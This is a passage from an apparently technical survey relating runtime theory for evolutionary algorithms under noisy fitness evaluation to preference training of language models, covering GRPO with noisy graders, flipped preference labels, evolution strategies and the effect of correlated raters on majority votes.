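where C depends on q and the mutation rate. If λ is of order log n, the total is of order n log n, the same as for the (1+1) EA without noise. No algorithm that relies only on unbiased mutation can do better than this order. The result also holds for the (1,λ) EA, which always discards the parent and continues from the best-scoring child, even if that child scores worse than the parent. When noise flips one bit per evaluation on average, C is about 14. A 100-bit string then needs about 65 children per round, and a string of 16,384 bits needs only 136.

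### The true child as a crossover

The difficulty in the proof is that the algorithm scores an altered copy of each child but keeps the true child. The copy is easy to analyse because mutation flips each bit with probability 1/n and noise flips it with probability q/n, which together look like one mutation at a rate of about (1+q)/n. Choosing the best of λ copies is therefore like running a noise-free algorithm with a higher mutation rate, and theorists already knew how fast such an algorithm improves.

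The next step is to find out how much of the apparent improvement is real. Where the altered copy differs from the parent, either mutation or noise flipped the bit. For long strings, mutation is responsible with probability about 1/(1+q), and only then does the true child have the new value. The true child therefore resembles the result of a biased crossover that takes each differing bit from the copy with probability about 1/(1+q) and from the parent otherwise.

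Suppose the parent is 11011001, with five ones, and the altered copy of its child is 11111101, with seven. They differ in the third and sixth bits. If q = 1, each difference is equally likely to come from mutation or from noise. Ignoring the small chance that mutation and noise flipped the same bit, the true child has five ones with probability 1/4, six with probability 1/2 and seven with probability 1/4. The child therefore gains one one on average, although it appears to gain two.

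In general, about a fraction 1/(1+q) of the apparent progress is real, minus at most about q/n bits per round for double flips. The search therefore moves forward if the apparent progress is large enough, and this is where the population size matters. The best-scoring copy looks worse than the parent only if all λ copies do. With probability of about e^(−(1+q)), neither mutation nor noise flips any bit, so the copy at least equals the parent. The probability that all λ copies are worse is then at most

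$$\left(1 - e^{-(1+q)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

This probability falls below 1/n² once λ reaches C ln n. Even if each such failure lost n bits, the average loss would be less than 1/n bits per round. On long strings, the expected gain from this many children exceeds that loss even when only one zero is left. In the (1+λ) EA, a wrong evaluation of the parent can also block a good child, but this slows the search by no more than a constant factor.

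This proof allows for errors in both directions, unlike the argument from one correct copy. But it requires noise that flips bits the way mutation does, so it doesn't cover Gaussian noise. It is also limited to OneMax, and Antipov and colleagues name LeadingOnes as a next step.

Their experiments suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on very long strings. At q = 0.01, the (1+λ) EA with about ln n children was clearly faster than the (1+1) EA even on 64-bit strings, where ln n is about four. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) had also found in experiments that roughly logarithmic populations were enough to withstand noise. On LeadingOnes, the (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm, which makes λ mutants and then λ crossovers in each round, was about as robust as the (1+λ) EA but often slower, because each round takes twice as many evaluations.

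### Populations against repeated evaluation

Neither remedy is better in every case. The table gives proven runtimes on OneMax, where f is the number of ones.

| Noise | Averaging a fixed number of evaluations | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit, any rate | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Gaussian, very large variance | Polynomial | Superpolynomial with more parents |
| Symmetric: score is f or 2n − f, equally likely | Exponential | Polynomial with more parents |
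| Reverse: score is f or −f, equally likely | Exponential | Polynomial with more children |
| Segmented: different noise at different distances from the optimum | Exponential | Exponential |

Qian and colleagues constructed the symmetric, reverse and segmented problems. Under symmetric noise with n = 100, a string with 90 ones scores 90 or 110 with equal probability, and a string with 89 ones scores 89 or 111. Every string therefore averages 100. The (1+1) EA accepts a worse child at least half the time, no matter how many evaluations it averages, so its search is almost random. The (μ+1) EA succeeds with 3 log₂ n parents, or about 20 here, because it discards the string with the lowest score and wrong scores are never lower than correct ones. It can lose its best string only if all 19 others receive wrong scores, which has a probability of about two in a million per round.

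Under reverse noise, every string's average score is zero, so averaging gives no information here either. But wrong scores are never higher than correct ones, so the (1+λ) EA succeeds with 8 log₂ n children because one correctly scored copy of the current solution is enough to keep its progress. In both problems, the population has to grow with n because any constant size leads to an exponential runtime.

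Resampling fails here because it averages the evaluations, not because it repeats them. Under reverse noise, the highest of several evaluations would almost always be the true fitness, and under symmetric noise the lowest would be. The two populations succeed because their selection rules depend on these extremes.

Gaussian noise has the opposite effect, because it makes extreme scores the least reliable. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search*, proved that the (μ+1) EA fails on OneMax when the noise variance is n³ or more, for every μ that is polynomial in n. At n = 100, this is a standard deviation of at least 1,000. All true scores lie between 0 and 100, so the algorithm discards strings almost at random.

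Adding parents doesn't help, because a larger μ lengthens each string's life but makes it reproduce less often, and the two effects cancel. The proof assumes only that a good string's risk of removal is at least half the average, or 1/(2(μ+1)) per round. The string then survives for at most about 2μ rounds on average. The algorithm chooses it as the parent in one round out of μ, so it has at most about two children. Since 37% of children are exact copies, it leaves at most about 0.74 copies of itself, and good strings die out faster than they multiply.

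### When to stop sampling

The segmented problem defeats both remedies because different stages of the search need different numbers of evaluations. For a string of 1,000 bits, the stages are as follows:

- With more than 20 zeros, every evaluation is correct.
- With 11 to 20 zeros, almost half of all evaluations return an inflated score. The average favours the better of two neighbouring strings by only 0.002 points, so a reliable comparison needs an enormous number of evaluations.
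- With six to ten zeros, 99.9% of evaluations rank strings correctly. The rest return a huge score that is larger for worse strings, and this is enough to make the average favour the worse string. One evaluation is usually right, and many are misleading.
- With five zeros or fewer, four fifths of evaluations return a huge negative number, and the algorithm again needs many evaluations.

Adding children is harmful between 11 and 20 zeros, because some of the many bad ones almost always receive an inflated score. Adding parents does not help near the optimum, because the large negative scores make the best string about as likely to be removed as any other.

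The adaptive rule of Qian and colleagues first evaluates each string once. If the scores differ by at least 3n but less than n⁴, the algorithm accepts the result. Otherwise, it evaluates each string n⁵ times and compares the averages. For n = 1,000, strings with eight and nine zeros normally differ by 4,000 points, which is above the lower limit of 3,000, so one evaluation each is enough. Strings with 15 and 16 zeros never differ by more than 2,032 points, so the algorithm evaluates each one n⁵ times. It does the same for strings with five zeros or fewer, because the gap is either below n or at least n⁴.

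This rule makes the runtime polynomial, but its limits fit the constructed problem exactly, and n⁵ is 10¹⁵ evaluations for a 1,000-bit string. The usual adaptive methods stop once a gap is large enough, whereas this rule continues if the gap is very large. The result is better evidence for varying the number of evaluations from one comparison to the next than for any particular stopping rule.

### The compact genetic algorithm

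The compact genetic algorithm, or cGA, can handle strong Gaussian noise without evaluating each string many times. For each bit, it stores the probability that the bit is a one, starting at 1/2, instead of storing candidates. In each round, it draws two strings from these probabilities and compares their scores. Wherever the strings differ, it moves that bit's probability by 1/K towards the better-scoring string's value. K acts as a population size because the probabilities behave like the shares of ones in a population of K strings.

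Suppose K = 100 and the string 0110 beats 0011 in the first round. The probability for the second bit rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the probability for the fourth falls to 0.49, and the other two stay the same. If noise made the wrong string win, the error shifts each of these two probabilities by only 0.01. The next comparison uses two newly drawn strings and has its own error. Over thousands of rounds, each probability accumulates evidence from many different pairs. The algorithm thus averages over different candidates instead of evaluating one repeatedly, which also matters when a repeated evaluation would return the same error.

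The steps have to be small because a probability that reaches zero stays there, and the algorithm can never again produce a one in that position. As a rough calculation, suppose 51% of a bit's steps go in the right direction and 49% in the wrong one. The probability then reaches zero before it reaches one in about 12% of cases with K = 100, and in about one case in 22,000 with K = 500.

Friedrich and colleagues proved that if K grows faster than σ²√n log n, the cGA finds the optimum of OneMax, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, within

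$$O\left(K\sigma^2\sqrt{n}\,\log(Kn)\right)$$

rounds of two evaluations each. The factor σ²√n reflects how little one comparison says about one bit. The bit matters most when the rest of the two strings tie, and the proof puts the probability of a tie at no less than order 1/√n. Even then, the proof guarantees the better string an advantage of only order 1/σ² over a coin toss.

The runtime therefore grows polynomially with the noise, and there is no noise level at which it suddenly becomes superpolynomial. Friedrich and colleagues call this graceful scaling. The bound on the runtime can still be large. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) points out that with σ = √n, it exceeds n³, or a million rounds for n = 100. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the cGA was about ten times as fast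 as a hill climber that resampled each string.

Choosing K in this way requires knowing the noise variance. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by starting with a low guess and doubling it until a run succeeds. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2020) describes another restart scheme that doesn't require knowing a suitable K in advance and uses much smaller values of K than the earlier theory suggested.

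### What the theorems assume

All these theorems, like the results for resampling, assume that errors are independent, both between evaluations of the same string and between candidates. The 0.0008 for 20 children comes from multiplying the error probabilities of separate evaluations. If one error affected the parent and all its copies alike, the probability would be 0.3, however many children the algorithm made. In the cGA, an error common to many comparisons would keep pushing the same probabilities in the wrong direction, and smaller steps would not cancel it. Independence alone is also not enough, because the errors in the segmented problem are independent, yet with six to ten zeros the worse string still has the better average.

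The theorems also assume that every candidate has a true fitness, whether or not anyone evaluates it correctly. The proofs rely on this fitness throughout to determine which scores are wrong, which children are worse than their parents, and when a run ends. A run ends successfully once it produces the string of all ones, even if noise gives that string a poor score.

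## The case that the remedies carry over to preference training

If preference training meets the assumptions of the noise theorems, namely that raters err independently and every response has a true score, then resampling and larger populations should help a language model much as they help the (1+1) EA. No published theorem covers all of preference training, but one mathematical model of GRPO comes close to the evolutionary theory, and several groups have trained language models on deliberately corrupted labels and rewards.

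### What corresponds to what

Resampling has one natural counterpart in preference training, while population size has three candidates.

| Evolutionary search | Preference training | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Several ratings of the same comparison | The ratings usually come from different people |
| Population size | Responses per prompt | Training keeps none of the responses |
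| Population size | Perturbed copies of the model in evolution strategies | Training discards the copies after each update |
| Population size | Distinct comparisons in the dataset | The comparisons do not compete with one another |

Collecting several ratings of the same response is the closest match to resampling, but it has to happen before the reward model is trained. A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so rescoring the response adds no information.

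Extra children protect the (1+λ) EA on LeadingOnes because some are exact copies. A language model seldom writes the same long response twice, so more responses per prompt can't protect it in the same way. GRPO is more like the compact genetic algorithm, which also adjusts probabilities in small steps. This comparison is an inference, and it implies that a small learning rate serves the same purpose as a large K.

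Adding distinct comparisons to the dataset also spreads the errors over many different pairs. Suppose each rating is wrong with probability 0.3, and the reward model has to learn that people slightly prefer answers with a worked example. The errors shrink the measured preference to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its true size, so the model needs about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many comparisons as with perfect labels. Taking the majority of nine votes lowers the error rate to 0.099, and the model then needs only 1.55 times as many comparisons. But each comparison now takes nine ratings, so the total is about 14 times the number needed with perfect labels, more than twice the total with single ratings. By this rough calculation, the model learns more from a fixed number of independent ratings if they are used on new comparisons rather than repeats, provided new comparisons are easy to produce.

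In a few systems, a preference label is literally a noisy fitness evaluation. REvolve, which Rishi Hazra and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to write and recombine reward functions for training simulated cars and robots. People compare the behaviour that different functions produce, and their preferences determine each function's fitness. However, these reward functions are computer programs, and none of the runtime theorems covers a search through programs.

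### GRPO as natural selection

The formal link comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, who modelled GRPO with a noisy yes-or-no reward. Every response in their model is either good or bad, and p is the probability that the language model writes a bad one. A grader, which could be an automatic checker or a person, approves some responses and rejects others. The discrimination index J measures how well the grader separates the two kinds:

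$$J = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad})$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader who ignores quality has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader approves bad responses more often than good ones.

To see how training changes p, write it in terms of a single adjustable parameter z, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For each response, GRPO changes z in proportion to the advantage multiplied by the slope of the response's log-probability with respect to z. This slope is 1 − p for a bad response and −p for a good one. Since bad responses appear with probability p and good ones with probability 1 − p, the average change is

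$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\left[p(1-p)A_{\text{bad}} - (1-p)p\,A_{\text{good}}\right] = -\eta\, p(1-p)\left(A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and the two A's are the average advantages of good and bad responses.

An approved response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average rewards of good and bad responses differ by exactly J. To get the advantages, we subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, σ. The mean cancels when we take the difference between the two average advantages, so they differ by J/σ. The value of σ depends on p, because rewards vary most when the grader approves half of all responses.

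The last step is to convert the change in z into a change in p. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J\,p^2(1-p)^2}{\sigma(p)}$$

This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. With two types, the standard equation contains the factor p(1 − p) once. The GRPO version squares this factor, because the language model seldom samples a rare kind of response and because a given change in z changes a rare response's probability less.

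Everything on the right-hand side except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad responses falls towards zero. A noisier grader makes this slower but does not change the destination.
- If J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall. It only drifts at random, because each group contains a limited number of responses.
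- If J is below zero, the share of bad responses rises towards one, and further training makes the model worse.

These conditions allow far more noise than those for the (1+1) EA, which fails on long OneMax strings when only a few per cent of evaluations are faulty. The (1+1) EA can lose its best string through one wrong comparison, whereas a wrong reward in GRPO only shifts some probabilities slightly. Larger groups also reduce the random drift, which Rad and colleagues liken to genetic drift in small populations. It falls with the square root of the number of responses per prompt.

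A grader can be accurate and still have a J of zero. If 90% of responses are good, a grader who approves everything is right 90% of the time, but the model learns nothing. A positive J doesn't help either if the language model never writes a good response to a prompt (p = 1). There is then nothing to reinforce, so p stays at 1, just as a probability of zero is permanent in the compact genetic algorithm. GRPO has no equivalent of mutation to bring back a missing response.

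### What nine votes buy

The equation from Rad and colleagues can be used to estimate the value of voting, although they did not study it. Suppose people approve or reject responses directly, and each person errs with probability 0.3, whether the response is good or bad. One vote gives J = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. A majority of nine independent votes raises J to 0.901 − 0.099 = 0.80.

When half of the responses are bad, σ is 0.5 in both cases, so doubling J doubles the speed of learning. The benefit grows later. Once nearly all responses are good, rewards vary mainly because of mistaken rejections, and σ approaches √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46 with one vote and √(0.099 × 0.901) = 0.30 with nine. The speed depends on the ratio of J to σ:

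$$\frac{0.40}{0.46} \approx 0.87 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.80}{0.30} \approx 2.7$$

Nine votes therefore make late learning about three times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for three votes and about 8.5 times for 25. With nine votes, the developer needs a third as many updates to reach the same low share of bad responses, which saves computing time. But each update uses nine times as many ratings, so the total number of ratings is about three times as high.

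A majority vote can make feedback less informative. Suppose lenient raters approve 90% of good responses and 70% of bad ones, so J is 0.2. A majority of nine such raters approves 99.9% of good responses and 90% of bad ones, and J falls to 0.1. Doerr and Sutton's condition for medians rules out this case because it requires each type of error to occur less than half the time. Using the share of approvals as the reward would avoid the problem, since it keeps the difference of 0.2 and reduces the noise.

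In ordinary preference training, the reward model grades the responses, so more votes help only to the extent that the better labels raise the reward model's own J.

### Training with an unreliable checker

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction with an automatic checker, not with human raters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, with eight attempts per problem. Tests established whether each program was correct, and the researchers then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. After two passes through 10,239 training problems, the averages over five runs were:

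| Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training switches from improving the model to ruining it where the equation predicts. A checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, while one slightly worse than chance ruined it. But after the same amount of training, every model trained with a noisy checker performed worse than the one trained with a clean checker. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes are too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

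Two of the checkers had the same J of 0.3, but the model learned more from the one that rejected too many correct programs. The equation shows why. When only 13% of programs are correct, a checker that approves 30% of those and nothing else gives few rewards, so σ is only about 0.19. With the lenient checker, σ is about 0.44, which makes learning less than half as fast. Late in training, the model would learn faster from the lenient checker.

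Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses, again with an automatic checker. They trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems with 16 attempts each, and randomly inverted the test results for all 16 attempts at a problem together. Late in training, the average score on new problems was within one percentage point of the 89% reached without inversions for inversion rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. The models' best scores fell by 8 points at a rate of 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The true losses could be larger, because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

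Inverting a whole group is an unusual error because it turns every advantage into its exact opposite. With inversion probability q, the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2q times the correct one, or 60% of it at q = 0.2. The checker is probably right the next time the same problem comes up, so training can reverse the error's effect.

When Plesner and colleagues inverted results separately for each program at a rate of 10%, the best score was 86%, compared with 89% when they inverted whole groups at the same rate and 90% without noise. Only two runs used separate errors, but the lower score is surprising because the theorems on offspring populations need errors to be independent between candidates. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 programs in a group are correct and the checker wrongly rejects one, that program gets an advantage of about −3.9, and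 training strongly discourages a correct answer. At an error rate of 10%, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one such rejection. Inverting an entire all-correct group gives every program the same reward, so all advantages are zero and the error does no harm.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87%, while with a 4-billion-parameter judge the score peaked at 70% and then fell. These were single runs. The judges' errors were also not random flips, so training may not tolerate them as it does random noise.

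The choice of model may also matter. Most of these experiments use Qwen models, and Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even with incorrect rewards. They also cite a rebuttal that found noise harms performance.

### Flipping preference labels

Experiments on reward models are closer to human feedback, because researchers can corrupt real preference labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of comparisons from four public datasets, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

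The Bradley–Terry model shows why random label flips do limited damage. Suppose one response truly wins 90% of comparisons with another. If 30% of the labels flip, it wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the labelled comparisons. The reward model learns a smaller gap, of about 0.7 points instead of 2.2, but still ranks the right response first. Random flips move every winning rate towards one half without crossing it, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they added flips.

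The paper's figures show more damage than its conclusion suggests. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would fall to 55% and lose most of its advantage over guessing. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, whose labels come from people. On UltraFeedback, which has machine-generated labels, every model kept at least 93%.

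One possible reason, which Shen and colleagues also suggest, is that the HH-RLHF labels contained more errors to begin with. If 18% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 37%.

A newer experiment used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate the difference between two responses on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced some of these ratings with random ones. With 25% replaced, their reward model matched the one trained on the original data, and it still learned something useful with 50% replaced. Because only three of the seven levels reverse a given preference, replacing 25% of the ratings reverses only about 11% of them, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. The finding is evidence that reward models tolerate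 moderate random error, but it doesn't show that they tolerate flip rates near one half.

Larger datasets should help average out such errors, but what they contain also matters. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons usually improved accuracy on similar data, by 2.4% to 4.7% for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data from the same source often brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. Training on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results on this test than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Unlike a string on OneMax, a comparison in a dataset may concern a different task from the one the developer cares about.

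### When random errors lower the final accuracy

The claim that noise affects only the speed of training holds for GRPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with the penalty, random errors also lower the accuracy at which training settles. Let s be the probability of a good response, s₀ its starting value and β the strength of the penalty. Apart from a small constant, each round of training changes s to

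$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-s_0}{s_0}\exp\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards at the current s. The exponent sets the pull of the reward against the pull of the penalty, and noise weakens it by lowering J.

Suppose s₀ = 0.5 and β = 1. With perfect rewards, repeating the formula takes s to nearly 100%. With an error rate of 0.3, s levels off at 69%. A majority of nine independent votes would raise this to 88%, so resampling can improve the final value of s as well as the speed of training. The size of the loss depends on the penalty, and with β = 0.1, even single votes take s above 99.9%.

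If the developer knows how often the grader errs, a correction can remove the bias from the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a formula from research on mislabelled data. If the grader wrongly approves bad responses at rate ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects good ones at rate ρ⁻, the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With both error rates at 0.3, an approval counts as 1.75 and a rejection as −0.75. A good response then receives an average reward of 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and a bad one receives 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, as with perfect grading. Individual rewards are as unreliable as before, because the correction adds no information about any particular response.

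In standard GRPO, this correction alone achieves nothing. Subtracting a constant from every reward, or dividing them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged after normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would be without noise and divide by that. They ran most of their tests with a variant, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all. The table gives some results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with artificial errors added to correct grades:

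| Model | Wrong approvals, wrong rejections | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |

The correction recovered part of the loss for Qwen and took Llama above its result with perfect grades, so it must do more than cancel errors. In Dr. GRPO, the formula amounts to dividing every advantage by J, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. A developer might get a similar gain by weakening the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues instead suggest that a regularising effect explains the extra gain.

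They also tried the method with existing reward models as graders, still on mathematics problems with known answers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside about 1,500 problems and altered half of the correct answers. One reward model approved only 2% of bad answers but rejected 39% of good ones. Correcting for this raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, and the other three combinations of language model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points.

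Gains of two or three points may be partly chance. In one comparison using standard GRPO, the formula without the adjusted standard deviation coincided with a drop from 76.5% to 72.8%. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra, that formula should leave the advantages unchanged, so the drop more likely reflects variation between runs. They instead read it as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary.

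For human feedback, the main difficulty is measuring the error rates. Measuring them requires responses whose true quality is known, which are easy to get for school mathematics but much harder to get for advice or essays. The correction also assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is good or bad, not on features such as its length.

### Population size in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies come closest to applying evolutionary search to a whole language model. In each round, the algorithm makes N copies of the model and adds small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy. It scores every copy on the training task and moves the original model towards the perturbations that did well:

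$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ε for a copy's perturbation, Z for its normalised score, α for the step size and N for the population size.

In principle, a larger N should also reduce the effect of scoring errors. If a rater overrated one copy, the update would move too far along that copy's perturbation, but the error would carry a weight of only 1/N. Independent errors in different copies' scores push the update in unrelated directions, so their combined effect should shrink roughly as 1/√N. This is an inference from the formula. The main experiments with language models have tested population size without rater noise.

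*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a population of 30 is enough to train models with billions of parameters. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller networks. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. An automatic checker scored the answers, and each method got the same number of evaluations. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 points on average across seven models, compared with 21 points for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-3B, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10% to 61%, while GRPO reached 33% at best.

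The same experiment also tested GRPO's group size. GRPO gained an average of 21.4 points with 30 responses per prompt and 21.3 with eight, so more responses brought little benefit when the checker was accurate and the total number of evaluations was fixed. They might help more with noisy rewards, but this experiment didn't test that. The success of 30 copies also isn't evidence of resistance to noise, because each copy always gave its most probable answer and the checker scored it exactly.

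The advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO also varies by task and measure. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained four models on mathematics problems with equal computing budgets. GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more on average, but evolution strategies did better when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

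With yes-or-no scores, a very small population may learn nothing in a round because all its copies tie. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) used pairs of copies, with a perturbation added to one copy and subtracted from the other. If a pair ties with probability q, all N pairs tie with probability qᴺ. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 problems per round, q was about 0.19. Training with two pairs collapsed, even though both pairs would tie in only 3.6% of rounds.

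Cho and Han traced the collapse largely to the normalisation of the scores. With only two values, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1, whatever the gap between them. A pair that did better by one lucky answer out of 16 then has the same influence as one that did better by ten. When Cho and Han switched normalisation off, small differences led to small updates. Two pairs were then enough to improve Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on both GSM8K and a question-classification task. The 0.5-billion-parameter model improved on the easier classification task but only avoided collapse on GSM8K. Cho and Han do not claim that two pairs are always enough.

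Ba and colleagues varied the population from 8 to 64 copies, this time with normalised scores. After 300 updates on GSM8K, the average training rewards were:

| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

The smallest model needed 32 copies to come within a hundredth of the reward it reached with 64, while the two larger models needed only 16. With eight copies, the smallest model got worse during training, falling from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300. Doubling the population also doubles the number of evaluations per update, so beyond these sizes the extra copies required many more evaluations for very little extra reward.

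Unlike Cho and Han, Ba and colleagues found that normalising the scores helped. The two results may be compatible, because Ba and colleagues scored single copies instead of pairs. If every copy scores around 0.8, unnormalised scores push the model towards all the random perturbations, good and bad, and subtracting the mean removes this push. With pairs, taking the difference between the two scores already removes it. A larger population also gives a more stable estimate of the standard deviation than two pairs.

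## Correlated raters and the value of another opinion

The gains from nine votes in the previous section depend on nine people making unrelated mistakes, but people often have reasons to make the same one. Suppose two responses describe a treaty, and the more fluent one gives the wrong year. Any rater who doesn't know the year will probably choose the fluent response, so asking a second rater who doesn't know it either adds little.

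### What correlation does to an average

Suppose k people rate the same comparison. Each person's error has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with every other person's error, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of a sum is the total of all its variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by k²:

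$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Extra raters shrink only the second term. The first, ρσ², stays the same however many people vote.

With n independent raters, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

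This is Kish's formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Ceiling | none | 20 | 5 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, nine raters provide as much information as about 3.5 independent raters, and no panel provides as much as more than five. Going from nine raters to 25 adds the equivalent of less than one independent rater.

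The formula applies to averages. For a majority vote, the error rate also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose each rater errs with probability 0.3 and ρ is 0.2. If the raters all give one shared verdict in a fifth of comparisons and vote independently in the rest, a majority of nine is wrong in 13.9% of cases (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.099). The error rate is higher if the correlation arises because some comparisons are harder than others. If each comparison's error rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean 0.3 (parameters 1.2 and 2.8), a majority of nine is wrong in 21.6% of cases, the same as a majority of three independent raters. Even an unlimited panel would be wrong in about 18% of comparisons, because in those most people choose the worse response.

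Whether errors are correlated also depends on what the developer wants to know. If the aim is to estimate the share of a population that prefers response A, and raters are picked from that population at random, the raters' errors are independent. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the average of m such ratings is unbiased and has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share. For p = 0.7, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with nine ratings and about 5 with 100. If the aim is instead to find the correct answer, the same ratings have correlated errors when many people share a misconception.

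Preference raters are also seldom a random sample. Developers often hire them through a few vendors, whose workers may share a region, a schedule and a set of instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies Kish's formula to groups of 200 workers, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, a value assumed for illustration. If the groups are independent, 1,000 workers count as about 48 independent workers. In 50 groups of 20, the same 1,000 would count as about 345, so recruiting from more places can be better than recruiting more people in the same place.

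### Nine model judges

The most detailed measurement of correlated errors used language models, not people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. Each model read two sentences and judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 sentence pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled every pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

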